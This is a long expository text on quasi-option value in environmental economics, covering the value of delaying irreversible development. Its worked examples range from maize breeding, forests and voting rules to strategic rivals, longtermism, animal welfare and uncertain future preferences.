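Fisher and Hanemann's demand equation is x = 23.7 − 8.6p and their supply equation is x = −420 + 213.2p, where x is billions of bushels a year and p is the price in dollars. The combined gain to buyers and growers is half the quantity sold times the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay, $2.76, and the lowest any grower would accept. With ordinary maize, this gain is $2.55 billion a year. In the best case for the new plant, the price falls to $1.31, sales nearly double, and the gain rises to $9.37 billion. The difference, $6.82 billion, is their figure for the largest benefit of preservation.

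This best case is fairly close to an earlier rough estimate by Fisher and Krutilla. They multiplied the $150 that American farmers spent on seed and preparation for each hectare by the 28 million hectares planted, and got about $4 billion a year, a number they called "highly conjectural".

Fisher and Hanemann treat every growing cost between the best case and a much worse one as equally likely, and set the range so that the new plant has a one in four chance of being cheaper to grow. When it is cheaper, the average gain is about $3.05 billion, so the average benefit of preservation is a quarter of that, or $0.763 billion. They also treat every result of development between a loss of $0.78 billion and a gain of $7 billion as equally likely.

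We can reproduce the $0.328 billion if the two results are independent. About $0.30 billion comes from cases in which the new plant turns out to be worth more than development. The rest comes from avoiding development that would have lost money in cases where breeding fails.

QOV also depends heavily on the assumed chance of finding a useful plant. If that chance were 10 per cent instead of 25, QOV would fall to $0.15 billion. At 50 per cent it would be $0.62 billion. Doubling the largest benefit of development to $14 billion, with the same 90 per cent chance that it pays, matters less and reduces QOV to $0.26 billion. The chance of a useful plant is therefore the most important input, but it also had the least evidence behind it, since nobody had a record of how often remote hillsides yield valuable relatives of crops. The figures are also yearly and undiscounted, so an agency would have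 to decide how many years of benefits to count, and how far off they are, before it could compare QOV with the profit from clearing the land.

Fisher and Hanemann's other method, surveying the planner, avoids these calculations, but the most a planner would pay for information can differ from the least the planner would accept to go without it. The two amounts are certain to match only if the planner considers extra income a full substitute for information. A planner who thinks no sum makes up for deciding in ignorance might offer a modest amount for information but demand an enormous one to go without it, and the theory provides no way to tell which amount is the QOV.

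### Forests, trends and uncertainty

Most forest studies calculate a threshold instead of QOV itself. Reed's *The decision to conserve or harvest old-growth forest* (1993) treats the value of the timber and the yearly benefit of the standing forest as randomly changing quantities. The owner should cut only when the ratio of timber value to yearly benefit passes a critical level. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets that level too low, so an owner who follows it cuts too early.

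Conrad (1996), in *Old-Growth Forest and Jobs*, estimated such a threshold for the Douglas fir region of western Washington and Oregon, where perhaps 17.5 per cent of the original old-growth forest was left. The results, which Conrad called "hurdle values", ranged from $2,089 to $7,173 per hectare, depending on the discount rate. If a survey showed that one more hectare of old growth was probably worth more than the hurdle value to the public, the government should preserve everything that remained outside the national parks. Like the $80,122 for Hells Canyon, these figures are thresholds for preservation and do not measure the forest's actual value or how much of that value comes from learning.

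A threshold can be low because people expect the forest to become more valuable or because they are unsure how valuable it will be. Only the second reason involves QOV. Suppose the timber on one hectare would bring in $10,000 whenever it is cut, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The next table shows the smallest yearly benefit from the standing forest that would justify leaving it alone for now, calculated in the same way as investment thresholds.

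| Expected growth of the benefit | Volatility | Smallest benefit that justifies waiting, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $500 |
| 3% a year | None | $200 |
| None | 30% | $200 |
| 3% a year | 30% | $95 |

With these numbers, growth alone or uncertainty alone reduces the threshold by $300, but adding the other reduces it by only another $105. Whichever factor the analyst adds second will therefore seem to matter little, so a study that reports a single "share due to uncertainty" has to state which factor it added first.

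Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002) compare the two most directly, in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*. They calculated how much primary rainforest the humid part of the country should keep when the benefits to people who never use the forest are uncertain but rising. They used stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the future to find the best choice at each stage for every possible state of the forest and its value. Uncertainty gave a substantial reason to conserve, but the upward trend in benefits mattered more, as did payments from other countries for the benefits they receive from the forest. Bulte and colleagues concluded that without those payments, Costa Rica may be right to clear more forest, even after counting QOV.

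The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a 1996 study by Albers and others found something similar, but that there is too little evidence to say whether the finding is general. It is consistent with the Hells Canyon study, where the trends were enough to settle the decision without any allowance for learning. It suggests that a forest agency with a small research budget should improve its estimate of what the forest is worth, and to whom, before estimating QOV.

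Thresholds also depend on how the analyst expects values to change. Forsyth (2000) calculated how valuable the scenery and recreation would have to be to justify preserving a wilderness such as Killarney Provincial Park in Ontario or the Headwaters Forest in California. Forsyth compared the usual model, in which that value can grow without limit, with one in which it levels off because a park can hold only so many visitors.

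Even a strict threshold may only postpone development, because a manager who reconsiders every year for a century has a hundred chances to find the threshold met. Conrad (1998), in *Wilderness*, simulated an imaginary area that a manager could leave alone, mine or log, or turn into a resort. Conrad assumed that the benefit of the wild area rose by 3 per cent a year on average, with a volatility of 30 per cent, and that the values of the resources and the resort also changed at random. In 1,000 runs of the model, each covering a century, the wilderness survived in 154. The manager extracted the resources and later built the resort in 727 runs, only extracted the resources in 27, and built the resort directly in 92.

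In this simulation, Conrad's manager waits mostly for better market conditions, and the value of learning about the wilderness is not measured. The solution counts the benefit of the wild area at its average and adds the value of being able to extract or build later, at a better price. So greater uncertainty about that benefit has no effect on the thresholds, although in the table above it reduced the benefit needed to justify waiting by more than half.

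### Do people wait when they should?

The 1974 theory concerns how a planner ought to choose. If people already choose this way, officials may allow for QOV without being told to. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested whether students who expected more information would keep more options open. They reported that their data "strongly supported" the irreversibility effect.

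A companion article, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making* (1996), added that the effect is compatible with behaviour that does not maximize expected utility. This makes the finding more useful, because people often break the rules of expected utility. It also means the students may have kept their options open for a reason other than Henry's, such as simply liking flexibility.

Choosing the more flexible option is easier than knowing how long to wait. *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) let people pay a fixed cost for an investment whose value moved at random and which might disappear at any moment. As in McDonald and Siegel's model, the best policy was to invest once the value exceeded the cost by a certain percentage. When that percentage was low, people came close to it on average. When it was medium or high, they invested too early, though they did wait for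 a higher value when the best percentage was higher.

In an earlier version of the study, Oprea and colleagues had 69 people play 80 rounds each. The players improved with practice and came near the best policy by the last 20 rounds. A government deciding whether to dam a canyon doesn't get that much practice. If officials resemble beginners in the laboratory, they will see that waiting has some value but won't wait long enough when that value is large.

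Corrigan, Kling and Zhao surveyed 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. According to the OECD, they estimated how much less people would pay for an improvement now because agreeing to it meant giving up another year to learn what it was worth to them. This reduction, called the "commitment cost", was more than 75 per cent of average willingness to pay. The prospect of learning counted against protecting the environment immediately because paying for the clean-up was the irreversible act. In a survey in Sardinia, by contrast, Strazzera and colleagues found that city residents would pay more for cautious plans for a coastal wetland when they heard that scientists might learn more about it.

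Both results concern what members of the public would pay, and the Iowa sample was small. Neither gives the QOV of a government's decision, which depends on what the government will learn and do.

### Guidance and a lawsuit

The OECD's guidance recommends that analysts draw a decision tree with three branches: develop now, preserve for good, or wait and choose later. Analysts then work out the best later choice for each possible piece of news and compare the branches' expected values. The guidance calls asking for the size of quasi-option value in some ways "not very sensible", because what matters is whether allowing for delay changes the decision.

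It also warns against listing QOV as one more benefit of a forest, like recreation or scenery. It quotes a textbook by Freeman and others, who call QOV "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". Adding QOV to the value of a plan that already allows for learning would count the same gain twice.

The OECD's guidance is less careful about which number it means by QOV. It defines QOV as the expected value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving permanently, whichever is larger. For the two-period valley, this gives $70 million − $60 million, or $10 million, whereas Arrow and Fisher's QOV was $20 million. When waiting is the better choice, the OECD's figure equals the Dixit-Pindyck option value. An official who subtracted it from the benefits of development, as if it were Arrow and Fisher's, would set too low a threshold for developing. If development brought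 in $15 million in the first period, it would be worth $65 million, and waiting would still be worth $70 million. The OECD's QOV would be $5 million, less than the $15 million lost by waiting, so the official would wrongly develop. Comparing the branches of the decision tree directly gives the right answer.

The US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, told agencies in its 2003 Circular A-4 that they could count the option to delay as a benefit if time would reduce uncertainty and some costs were irreversible. It also told them to analyse the burden of delay, including any harm to health, safety and the environment. The office replaced the circular in 2023, but an executive order of January 2025 called for the 2003 version to return. British Treasury guidance of 2009 on adapting public projects to climate change describes real-options analysis, which suits projects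 such as flood walls that engineers can raise later.

In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), an American appeals court considered whether an agency must calculate the value of delay. The Interior Department draws up five-year programmes for leasing the seabed to oil and gas companies. An environmental group challenged the 2012–2017 programme, arguing among other things that the department should have put a figure on the value of waiting. People might judge drilling differently once they knew more about spills, or about technologies that could make extraction cleaner.

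The court accepted that delay has economic value for this reason, but it rejected the challenge. It held that the department's qualitative discussion of the value of waiting was enough, because methods for quantifying the environmental and social part of that value were not yet well established. The judges left open whether an agency would act irrationally if it ignored an established method. The decision therefore gives QOV some legal recognition but gives agencies little reason to be the first to measure it.

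### Can an unmeasured value justify any delay?

Agencies have other reasons for leaving out QOV. Their usual method uses one best estimate of each benefit. To calculate QOV, the analyst has to defend a set of probabilities and an estimate of when new information will arrive, and opponents of the decision can attack both.

People can cite QOV against any irreversible project without calculating it. In the standard model it is never negative, so an opponent can say that the analysis left out the value of waiting, and will usually be right. An agency that accepted this as enough reason to wait would never approve an irreversible project.

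One remedy is to calculate how large the missing value would have to be to change the decision. *Natural Resource Damages* (2011) describes such a test for benefits that nobody can price. If a ski resort would bring in $10 million and the measurable benefits of leaving the land wild are $3 million, leaving it wild is justified only if the remaining benefits are worth at least $7 million. The same test can be applied to QOV. The electricity authority's dam is worth $10 million if built now and $4.2 million if built in ten years without any news, so QOV must be at least $5.8 million to justify a ten-year wait. Perfect news would be worth $12.7 million, so the authority should wait only if it expects the actual news to be at least 46 per cent as valuable as perfect news.

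The authority can also calculate an upper limit on QOV. Partial information is never worth more than full information, so QOV cannot exceed the expected loss that full information would prevent. In the two-period valley example that loss was 20, so when development brought in 25 immediately, no study could have justified waiting. People who ask for a delay should be able to say what they expect to learn, by when, and what result would change the decision. QOV does not support a moratorium if no research is planned and no other news is expected, though there may be other good reasons for one.

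These limits are much less useful when the possible loss is huge and very unlikely. Suppose development has a one in a thousand chance of causing a $20 billion loss that full information would prevent. QOV could then be as high as $20 million, the same as in the valley. If the chance is one in ten thousand, QOV could be at most $2 million. In a valley where waiting costs $10 million, QOV might justify a delay at the higher probability but not at the lower one, and few studies can tell two such small probabilities apart.

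## Who is assumed to learn, and who decides later?

In almost every calculation so far, the same planner gives up something today, learns the valley's value and then acts on it. In practice, a planner who waits often leaves the choice to someone else, such as a new government or a different electorate, and a rival may develop the valley first. The value of waiting then depends on what the later decision-maker does with the information.

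### Where the assumption enters the formula

Traeger writes the problem of a planner who expects to learn as

max over x₁ of E[max over x₂ of v(x₁, x₂, θ)]

Here x₁ is today's choice and x₂ is the choice in the next period. Each is 0 for preserving the valley and 1 for developing it. The unknown fact, such as the valley's value, is θ, and v is the payoff function, which measures how good each outcome is. If x₁ is 1, x₂ must also be 1, because nobody can undo development.

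The inner maximization assumes that someone will know θ before choosing x₂ and will choose it to maximize the same v that today's planner uses. It also assumes that a valley left wild today will still be available then, so nobody else will have developed it. None of this follows from irreversibility or from the arrival of news.

To drop these assumptions, we can replace the inner maximization with a rule d(θ), which gives what the later decider will do when the truth is θ. Waiting is then worth E[v(0, d(θ), θ)]. The rule today's planner would have followed makes this value as high as possible, and many other rules make it lower.

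If today's planner and the successor who decides later have different goals, the value of waiting falls only if the difference changes what the successor does. In the two-period valley, later development is worth $50 million and the wild valley is worth either $100 million or $10 million. A successor who cares 60 per cent as much about wild land would value it at $60 million or $6 million, and would still preserve it in the first case and develop it in the second. A successor who cares 40 per cent as much would value it at $40 million or $4 million, and would develop it in both cases.

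### A successor who may ignore the news

Suppose the later decider will use the information well with probability q, and will otherwise develop the valley regardless. Waiting is worth 70 in the first case and 50 in the second, so on average it is worth

70q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 20q

The gain from news falls from 20 to 20q. Developing now is worth 60, so today's planner should wait only if q is above 0.5. If development brought in 15 in the first period instead of 10, q would have to be above 0.75.

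The less accurate the information, the more reliable the successor must be to justify waiting. If the report is right four times in five, the gain from news is 11.2 and waiting is worth 50 + 11.2q, so q must be above about 0.89.

Some successors do worse than ignore the news. The table shows four possibilities.

| What the later decider does | Value of waiting | Gain or loss from the news |
|---|---|---|
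| Preserves the valley only if it is worth 100 | 70 | +20 |
| Develops it whatever the news | 50 | 0 |
| Preserves it whatever the news | 46 | −4 |
| Preserves it only if it is worth 10 | 26 | −24 |

The last row is plausible. A survey that finds spectacular scenery may attract a resort company with influence over the government, while nobody objects to protecting land that nobody wants to build on. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10, or 26. If the same successor had learned nothing and gone by the averages, they would have developed the valley, and waiting would have been worth 50. Learning therefore lowers the value of waiting by 24.

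This is consistent with the proof that quasi-option value (QOV) is never negative. The proof relies on the planner being able to ignore unhelpful news, but today's planner cannot make a successor ignore it.

More generally, let g be the probability that the later decider preserves a valley worth 100, and h the probability that they preserve one worth 10. Waiting is worth 50 + 20g − 24h. If the later decider preserves 90% of the valleys worth 100 and 30% of those worth 10, waiting is worth 60.8, barely more than developing now.

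Today's planner may also be able to make the later decider more reliable, for instance by setting up an independent agency. Raising q from 0.4 to 0.8 would increase the value of waiting from 58 to 66. Without the reform, the planner would develop now and get 60, so the reform is worth 6. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 would be worth nothing, because the planner would develop now in either case.

### Commitment against flexibility

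A planner who distrusts a successor can also limit the successor's choices. Suppose a law allows development only if the four-in-five report finds that the valley has a low value. Waiting is then worth 61.2, even if the successor would otherwise develop the valley regardless of the report. Such a law works only if a court can check the report.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider the harder case in which only the later decider sees the news. Their main example is a person who expects to be tempted to overspend. They treat the person as two decision makers, an earlier self who sets the rules and a later self who spends the money. The later self maximizes

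θU(c) + βW(k)

Here c is spending, k is what remains for the future, and U and W measure the satisfaction from each. θ is the later self's need for money. The factor β is below 1 if the later self gives the future less weight than the earlier self would. The earlier self cannot observe θ, so its only remedy is to rule out some levels of spending in advance.

Say the person has $100, θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money. The earlier self would like to spend about $33 if the need is low and $60 if it is high. With β at 0.5, a later self who was free to choose would spend $50 or $75. The best rule depends on β:

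- If β is at least 0.58, the earlier self should allow only $33 and $60. The later self will then choose the right one.
- If β is between 1/3 and 0.58, a later self with a low need would take the $60. To keep the two cases apart, the earlier self has to allow more spending than it would like.
- If β is 1/3 or less, the earlier self should fix spending at $50 and leave no choice at all, although the later self will have useful information.

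The lower limit of 1/3 is the ratio of the two possible needs. If the needs were 0.2 and 1.8, it would be worth leaving the later self some choice as long as β was above 1/9. Flexibility is therefore most valuable when the news could matter a lot and the two selves disagree only a little.

Amador and colleagues find that when needs vary continuously, the best rule always treats everyone above some level of need alike. If the probabilities of different needs meet a certain condition, this rule is just a minimum level of saving. People at the top of the range would spend more than their earlier selves would approve of in any circumstances, so letting them choose has no benefit. The same reasoning can justify a constitutional cap on public spending if citizens expect governments to spend too much. A cap has a drawback because a constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency, as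 Halac and Yared point out.

Investors may also distrust their own future decisions. Their preferences are time-inconsistent if their ranking of two future outcomes changes as those outcomes get closer. Grenadier and Wang added such investors to a real-options model in 2007. These investors still have a reason to wait when they are uncertain, but fear of acting badly later pushes them to invest sooner.

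Suppose developing the valley pays at once, while the benefits of keeping it wild arrive slowly. A planner who will later be impatient, and count slow benefits at only 40 per cent of their value, will then develop even a valley worth 100 if left wild. Waiting is therefore worth only 50. A planner who foresees this impatience should develop now for 60, while one who doesn't will wait, expecting 70.

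### Taking the choice away from a successor

Governments sometimes bind their successors by spending money before the successors can. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, model a government that wants low public spending but knows that its successor will want more. Debt leaves the successor with less to spend. If the conservative government is more stubborn than its successor, in a sense the model defines, it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in office. Public spending ends up between the levels that each government would have chosen if it had held power throughout.

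A government that builds an irreversible project, such as a dam, makes that choice for every later government. If it expects a successor to misuse the choice, building may be its best decision even when a government that would stay in power should wait.

Binding the successor can also favour preservation. In the earlier variation where the wild valley is worth 100 with probability 0.95, making it a permanent reserve is worth 95.5. Waiting for the news is worth 97.5 if the successor is perfectly reliable, but only 50 if the successor will develop regardless. The planner should prefer the permanent reserve unless q is above about 0.96. The standard theory recommends leaving the valley wild to keep the choice open, whereas here the planner leaves it wild and also closes the choice. This requires that no later parliament can repeal the protection.

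### When the later decider is an electorate

A group of voters can make poor use of the option to wait even if each voter is well informed and careful. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) study voters who can approve an irreversible project now or vote on it again in the next period. Each voter knows how the project would affect them in the current period, but learns how it would affect them in the next period only if the group waits.

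A hypothetical project gives each winner in a very large electorate $80 per period and costs each loser $20. Every voter has an even chance of being a winner in each period, whatever happened before. The project is worth $30 per voter per period on average, so adopting it at once is worth $60 per voter over two periods.

If voters must decide now or never, even the current losers vote for the project, because they lose $20 now but expect to gain $30 later. If they can vote again, a simple majority in the next period is as likely to reject the project as to approve it, so waiting is worth $15, half of the expected $30. The current losers prefer this to the $10 they would expect from adopting the project now, so they vote to wait. They are in the majority half the time, so the average value per voter falls from $60 to $37.50.

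Requiring a two-thirds majority solves the problem. Only about half of the voters will be winners in the next period, so the project would certainly fail a vote then, and waiting has no value. The current losers therefore vote for the project, and it passes unanimously.

The option to wait can also help a bad project pass. Suppose winners gain $20 and losers lose $80. If the vote is now or never, everyone votes against the project, since even a current winner expects to lose $10 overall. If a simple majority can approve it later, waiting has an expected cost of $15. Current winners then vote for it at once, because they collect $20 now and the project may be approved later anyway. A two-thirds rule prevents this too.

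In Messner and Polborn's model, the best voting rule requires a majority of about 64 to 67 per cent if voters are equally likely to win or lose and all levels of cost are equally likely. They also find that, even under the best rule, a society may be better off without the option to wait. A single planner who can stick to a decision is never worse off for having that option.

So far the voters have learned by waiting. Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, considers reforms such as freer trade, where people find out whether they are winners only while the reform is in force. Voters can return to the old policy at any time. They face two dangers that a single decision maker does not:

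- Once enough people know they have won, they can make the reform permanent. Strulovici calls this the "loser trap".
- If too few people have found out that they are winners, the others can end the reform. This is "winner frustration".

Both make it less attractive to try a reform. Let s be a person's yearly payoff under the old policy and w a winner's average yearly payoff under the reform, while losers get nothing. Someone who ignores the value of learning will support the reform only while the probability p of being a winner is at least s/w. A single decision maker will continue it at lower probabilities, down to

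p = μs / (μw + w − s)

Here μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which winners discover that they have won. If the discount rate is 10 per cent a year and winners take ten years on average to find out, μ is 1. If s is 1 and w is 2, a single decision maker should then continue until p falls to 1/3. In a very large electorate, voters stop when p falls to 1/2, because no one has enough influence over later votes to make use of what they learn.

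Requiring unanimity for the reform removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse. Strulovici shows that the best result in the main model can come from a rule that raises the number of votes needed to continue the reform on a fixed schedule. The number rises because the longer a good reform has lasted, the more winners it should have revealed.

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simpler version in the laboratory. In theory, majority rule should lead groups to abandon experiments too readily, and a rule that prevents votes partway through should do better. In the laboratory, simple majority did better, apparently because players' mistakes do less harm under it. This is a reason to be careful about designing institutions on the assumption that later deciders will be perfectly rational.

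### Rivals who can move first

Independent owners also make decisions that affect one another. *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions* (Fujii and Ishikawa, 2011) studies two players who can each develop now or wait.

Suppose development earns two companies a total of 10 today. In the second period it will earn them another 40 or lose them 16, with equal chances, and they will know which before that period starts. If they both develop now, they share 10 + 20 − 8, or 22, on average. If they both wait, they develop only in the good case and share 20 on average. Developing now is therefore better for them as a pair.

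Now suppose a company that moves first while the other waits bears the whole loss in the bad case but keeps only a fifth of the later gain in the good one, and the company that follows gets the rest. If no news is coming, both develop at once and get 11 each. If news is coming, each would rather follow the other, which is worth 0.8 × 20, or 16. Going first is worth only 10 + 4 − 8, or 6, so both wait and get 10 each, which leaves them worse off than if no news were coming.

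A regulator could restore the better result by offering development rights that expire today. The Dixit-Pindyck option value, which cannot be negative for a single planner, is minus 2 here.

If moving first has an advantage, the companies may instead act too early. Suppose the bad case loses 32 instead of 16, and a company that moves first keeps nine-tenths of the later gain. Together, the companies would now get 20 by waiting and 14 by developing immediately. But a company that develops while the other waits gets 10 + 18 − 16 = 12, more than the 10 it would get if both waited. The other company would then get 2 by waiting and 7 by developing too. Both therefore develop immediately and get 7 each.

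When two companies hold the same option, one can destroy it for the other by using it first. Economists call this preemption. Both companies would benefit from a binding agreement to wait, but neither gains by waiting alone. Countries that share a fishery and companies racing to release an AI system can face the same pressure.

Competition can remove the high investment threshold in McDonald and Siegel's model. In Pindyck's main case, a firm that can build a factory for $100 million should wait until the factory would be worth $200 million. Suppose instead that two firms can build it and only the first to do so will earn anything. If both planned to wait for a value of $200 million, either could win the whole market by building at a value of $199 million. The other would then prefer to build at $198 million, and each would keep undercutting the other. According to Kijima and Shibata, a firm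 in a winner-takes-all market invests as soon as the project is worth slightly more than it costs, so the ordinary net present value rule applies again.

A regulator can prevent a race only with enough control over the participants. Fujii and Ishikawa (2012), in *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions*, conclude that a regulator may be unable to use the option to delay when the players have different information. In their earlier paper, they suggest that the opportunity to develop could also disappear for good when the official in charge changes. Today's official would then have to choose between developing now and never developing.

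Control can also be divided between a planner, who decides when development may start, and a private company, which decides how large it will be. Zeitouni and Freeman (1998) study this case in *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource*. In their model, the company chooses a larger project than is best for society, so the planner should wait until environmental costs have fallen further than they would need to for a project of the right size.

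### Leaving the choice to future generations

Longtermists, who hold that the most important effects of what people do now include those on the far future, use a similar argument on a much larger scale. Human extinction is irreversible, and people today may be badly mistaken about what makes a future good. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that this gives humanity reason to preserve its ability to recognize what is valuable and act on it. The same reasoning supports postponing any permanent arrangement, such as a constitution that nobody could amend.

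The argument may appeal even to someone who fears that the future will be bad on balance. If humanity survives, later people can learn more and change course, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

Critics object that the value of keeping the option open depends on later people learning the truth and acting well. If the future goes badly, it will likely be because those in power are cruel, mistaken or indifferent, or because nobody is in control. Such people would be unlikely to use the option, and people who would use it well would probably have created a good future anyway.

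One reply is that later people don't need to be very reliable when the stakes are high. In the valley example, q had to be above 0.5 because waiting cost 10 and perfect use of the news was worth 20. If the wild valley, when it proved valuable, were worth 1,050 instead of 100, perfect use would be worth 400, and q would only have to be above 0.025.

But this assumes the worst a later decider can do is develop the valley. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance of a successor who causes an outcome 1,000 worse than development. Then q would have to be above 0.275. High stakes lower the required reliability only if they do not also increase the damage a bad successor can do.

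The critics' objection also depends on when later people are reliable, and an average over all possible futures hides this. For illustration, count extinction as zero, and suppose that a surviving humanity has a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth minus 200. Without any ability to change course, survival would be worth 60 − 80, or minus 20. If people in the bad future would recognize the problem and bring the value up to zero with probability q, survival would be worth

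60 − 80(1 − q)

This is positive if q is above 0.25, so partial reliability can be enough. But survival can have negative value even if later people usually decide well. Suppose they would do so in 65 per cent of all futures, including every good one. Good futures account for 60 of those 65 percentage points, so people would change course in only 5 of the 40 points of bad futures. Then q is 5/40, or 0.125, and survival is worth minus 10.

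These numbers are only illustrative. If the bad future were worth minus 100, for instance, survival would be worth 20 even if nobody could change course later. The option matters most to people who are pessimistic about the future, but they also have the most reason to doubt that later people would use it well. To rely on it, they need some reason to think that people in a bad future could still recognize what had gone wrong and would have the power to correct it.

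## Whose benefits and whose waiting costs do the models count?

The payoff function determines whose gains and losses make an outcome good or bad. It can include those who have no power over the later choice. For example, an agency deciding whether to flood a valley can count what children would enjoy there, even though they have no say in the decision. Almost every model so far adds up only benefits to people.

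### Animals in the sum

The $895,000 estimate for preserving Hells Canyon came entirely from anglers and hunters, so the canyon's animals counted only because people wanted to catch or shoot them. Carlier and Treich (2020) argue in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* that this is typical. They searched fifty leading economics journals and found 32 articles on animal welfare, animal rights or speciesism, compared with 290 on meat.

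Treich (2025), in *Animal Economics*, writes a payoff function that includes animals in two ways. In its simplest form, an animal with welfare u adds

(a + α₁ + α₂ + …) × u

Here a is the weight the modeller gives the animal directly, and each α measures how much one person cares about it. If a is zero, the animal's welfare counts only indirectly, to the extent that people care about it. Sunstein appeals to this concern when he writes that estimates of climate damage must include the loss of animals, "if only because human beings care about them".

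Stated willingness to pay is a poor guide to how animals fare. Treich cites a survey in which people offered similar sums to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil spills. Counting animals directly avoids this, but the modeller must choose the weight a. Blackorby and Donaldson gave humans and farm animals equal weight in 1992. Carlier and Treich doubt that many people would accept this for a rat or an insect, and suggest weights that differ between species.

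Counting animals' welfare in the two-period valley example can reduce the quasi-option value (QOV) to zero. Suppose the animals' own welfare is worth $80 million if the valley stays wild in the second period, in addition to the $100 million or $10 million the wild valley is worth to people. The wild valley is then worth $180 million or $90 million, and preserving it for good is worth $126 million on average. Developing it later is worth only $50 million, so finding out how much people value the valley could no longer change the decision.

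### What if later people want something else?

People who are not yet born pose a different problem, because nobody knows what they will want. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, study a planner with a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. Using an amount c in a year gives satisfaction u(c), and each extra unit adds less than the one before. At some unknown date tastes will change, once. The satisfaction from any amount will then be multiplied by 1 + α, with probability q, or by 1 − β. The average multiplier is

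Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

If Γ is 1, the planner should use the resource as if tastes would never change. If the planner knows when the change will come, it should use less at first when Γ is above 1 and more when Γ is below 1. Uncertainty about future tastes is therefore no reason to conserve in this model. To have a reason, the planner must expect later people to care more about the resource on average, as Krutilla did when he predicted growing demand for wild places.

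Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Global Environmental Risks*, give a two-period version. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the amount used, and there are 100 units to divide, the first generation should use 100/(1 + bΓ). The discount factor b is the weight on second-period satisfaction. In the last column of the table it is 0.41, which corresponds to discounting at 3 per cent a year for thirty years.

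| Possible multipliers, equally likely | Γ | Units used first, no discounting | Units used first, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 50 | 71 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 1 | 50 | 71 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 40 | 62 |
| 0.5 or 1 | 0.75 | 57 | 76 |

The first two rows are the same because the later generation has nothing to decide. It uses whatever is left, however much it enjoys doing so. The full model gives the same result because multiplying all satisfaction by the same number does not change the best rate of use. News about tastes cannot improve any choice, so QOV is zero.

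Later people do have a choice about the valley. Suppose they are equally likely to value the wild valley at 80 or at 20, for an average of 50, and that developing it later is also worth 50. They will keep it wild if they value it at 80 and develop it if they value it at 20, so waiting is worth 65, the average of 80 and 50. That is 15 more than the wild valley's average value, and more than the 60 from developing now. Beltratti and colleagues say that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's results also require an asymmetric distribution, but here the possible tastes are symmetric and the asymmetry comes from the later choice.

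A second version of their model does include such a choice, because people also get satisfaction from the stock itself, as they do from a standing forest. The planner stops clearing when the last hectare would give as much satisfaction by standing forever as by being used up:

v′(S) / δ = u′(0)

The left side is the yearly satisfaction from one more standing hectare, divided by the discount rate δ. The right side is the satisfaction from starting to clear. Suppose v rises with the logarithm of the area S, and the planner would keep 40 hectares with today's tastes. The planner would keep 60 hectares if the value people place on standing forest rose by half, and 20 if it fell by half.

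Before the change, the best area lies somewhere between 20 and 60. It is easy to calculate if every hectare cleared adds the same satisfaction, which is simpler than what Beltratti and colleagues assume. With λ as the yearly chance that tastes change, the planner should keep

40 × [δ + λq(1 + α)] / (δ + λq)

If δ and λ are both 5 per cent and the rise and fall are equally likely, this is about 47 hectares. The size of the possible fall, β, does not affect this number, because later people who care less can clear the extra land. In the paper's version, clearing a lot of land at once adds less satisfaction per hectare, so later people would have to spread the clearing over time. The planner may then keep less than 40 hectares if a rise in appreciation is unlikely.

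Even expecting people to care more about the environment later may not justify conserving more now. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004) show in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences* that the earlier results depend on treating the enjoyment of consumption and of the environment as separate. If the enjoyment of one affects the enjoyment of the other, the best policy also depends on how patient the society is, how good its environment is at the start and when tastes will change. A society with a healthy environment and good prospects for growth may do best to consume more now, to insure against having to go without later.

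Γ is also hard to observe. In the model without satisfaction from the stock, later people use the resource at the same rate whether their enjoyment has gone up or down, so nobody could infer the multiplier from their behaviour. Saying that one generation enjoys a forest 50 per cent more than another is partly a moral judgement about how to compare them. The planner in these models is also neutral towards risk in satisfaction. A planner who was especially anxious not to leave a generation badly off might conserve more even when Γ is 1.

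### Discounting later people

The discount rate in these models applies to satisfaction, so it gives later people less weight because they live later. In the table, it gives the first generation 71 of the 100 units even when tastes stay the same. The two generations would share equally only if Γ were about 2.4. In the forest example, with today's tastes, halving the discount rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent would double the area kept from 40 hectares to 80, whereas a 50 per cent rise in appreciation added only 20 hectares.

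Discounting also reduces the influence of tastes that have yet to develop. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert find that, when enjoyment of consumption and of the environment are separate, the planner should act on a weighted average of present and expected future concern for the environment. The weight on future concern is λ/(δ + λ), where δ is the discount rate and λ is the annual rate at which a change in tastes is expected to arrive. If the change is expected in twenty years on average, λ is 5 per cent, so future concern gets half the weight at a discount rate of 5 per cent and five-sixths at 1 per cent.

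The electricity authority had a different reason to discount, since it could invest money at 9 per cent. That reason is compatible with caring equally about everyone, but it does not mean that a wild valley loses value at the same rate as money. *Ecological intuition versus economic reason* (2012) defines a separate "ecological discount rate" in a model where ordinary goods can keep growing but the quality of the environment cannot. For example, at a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a benefit of $100 in a century is worth about $2 today. If the value of wild land rises by 3 per cent a year relative to other goods, a benefit from that land in a century that would be worth $100 at today's values is worth about $38 today.

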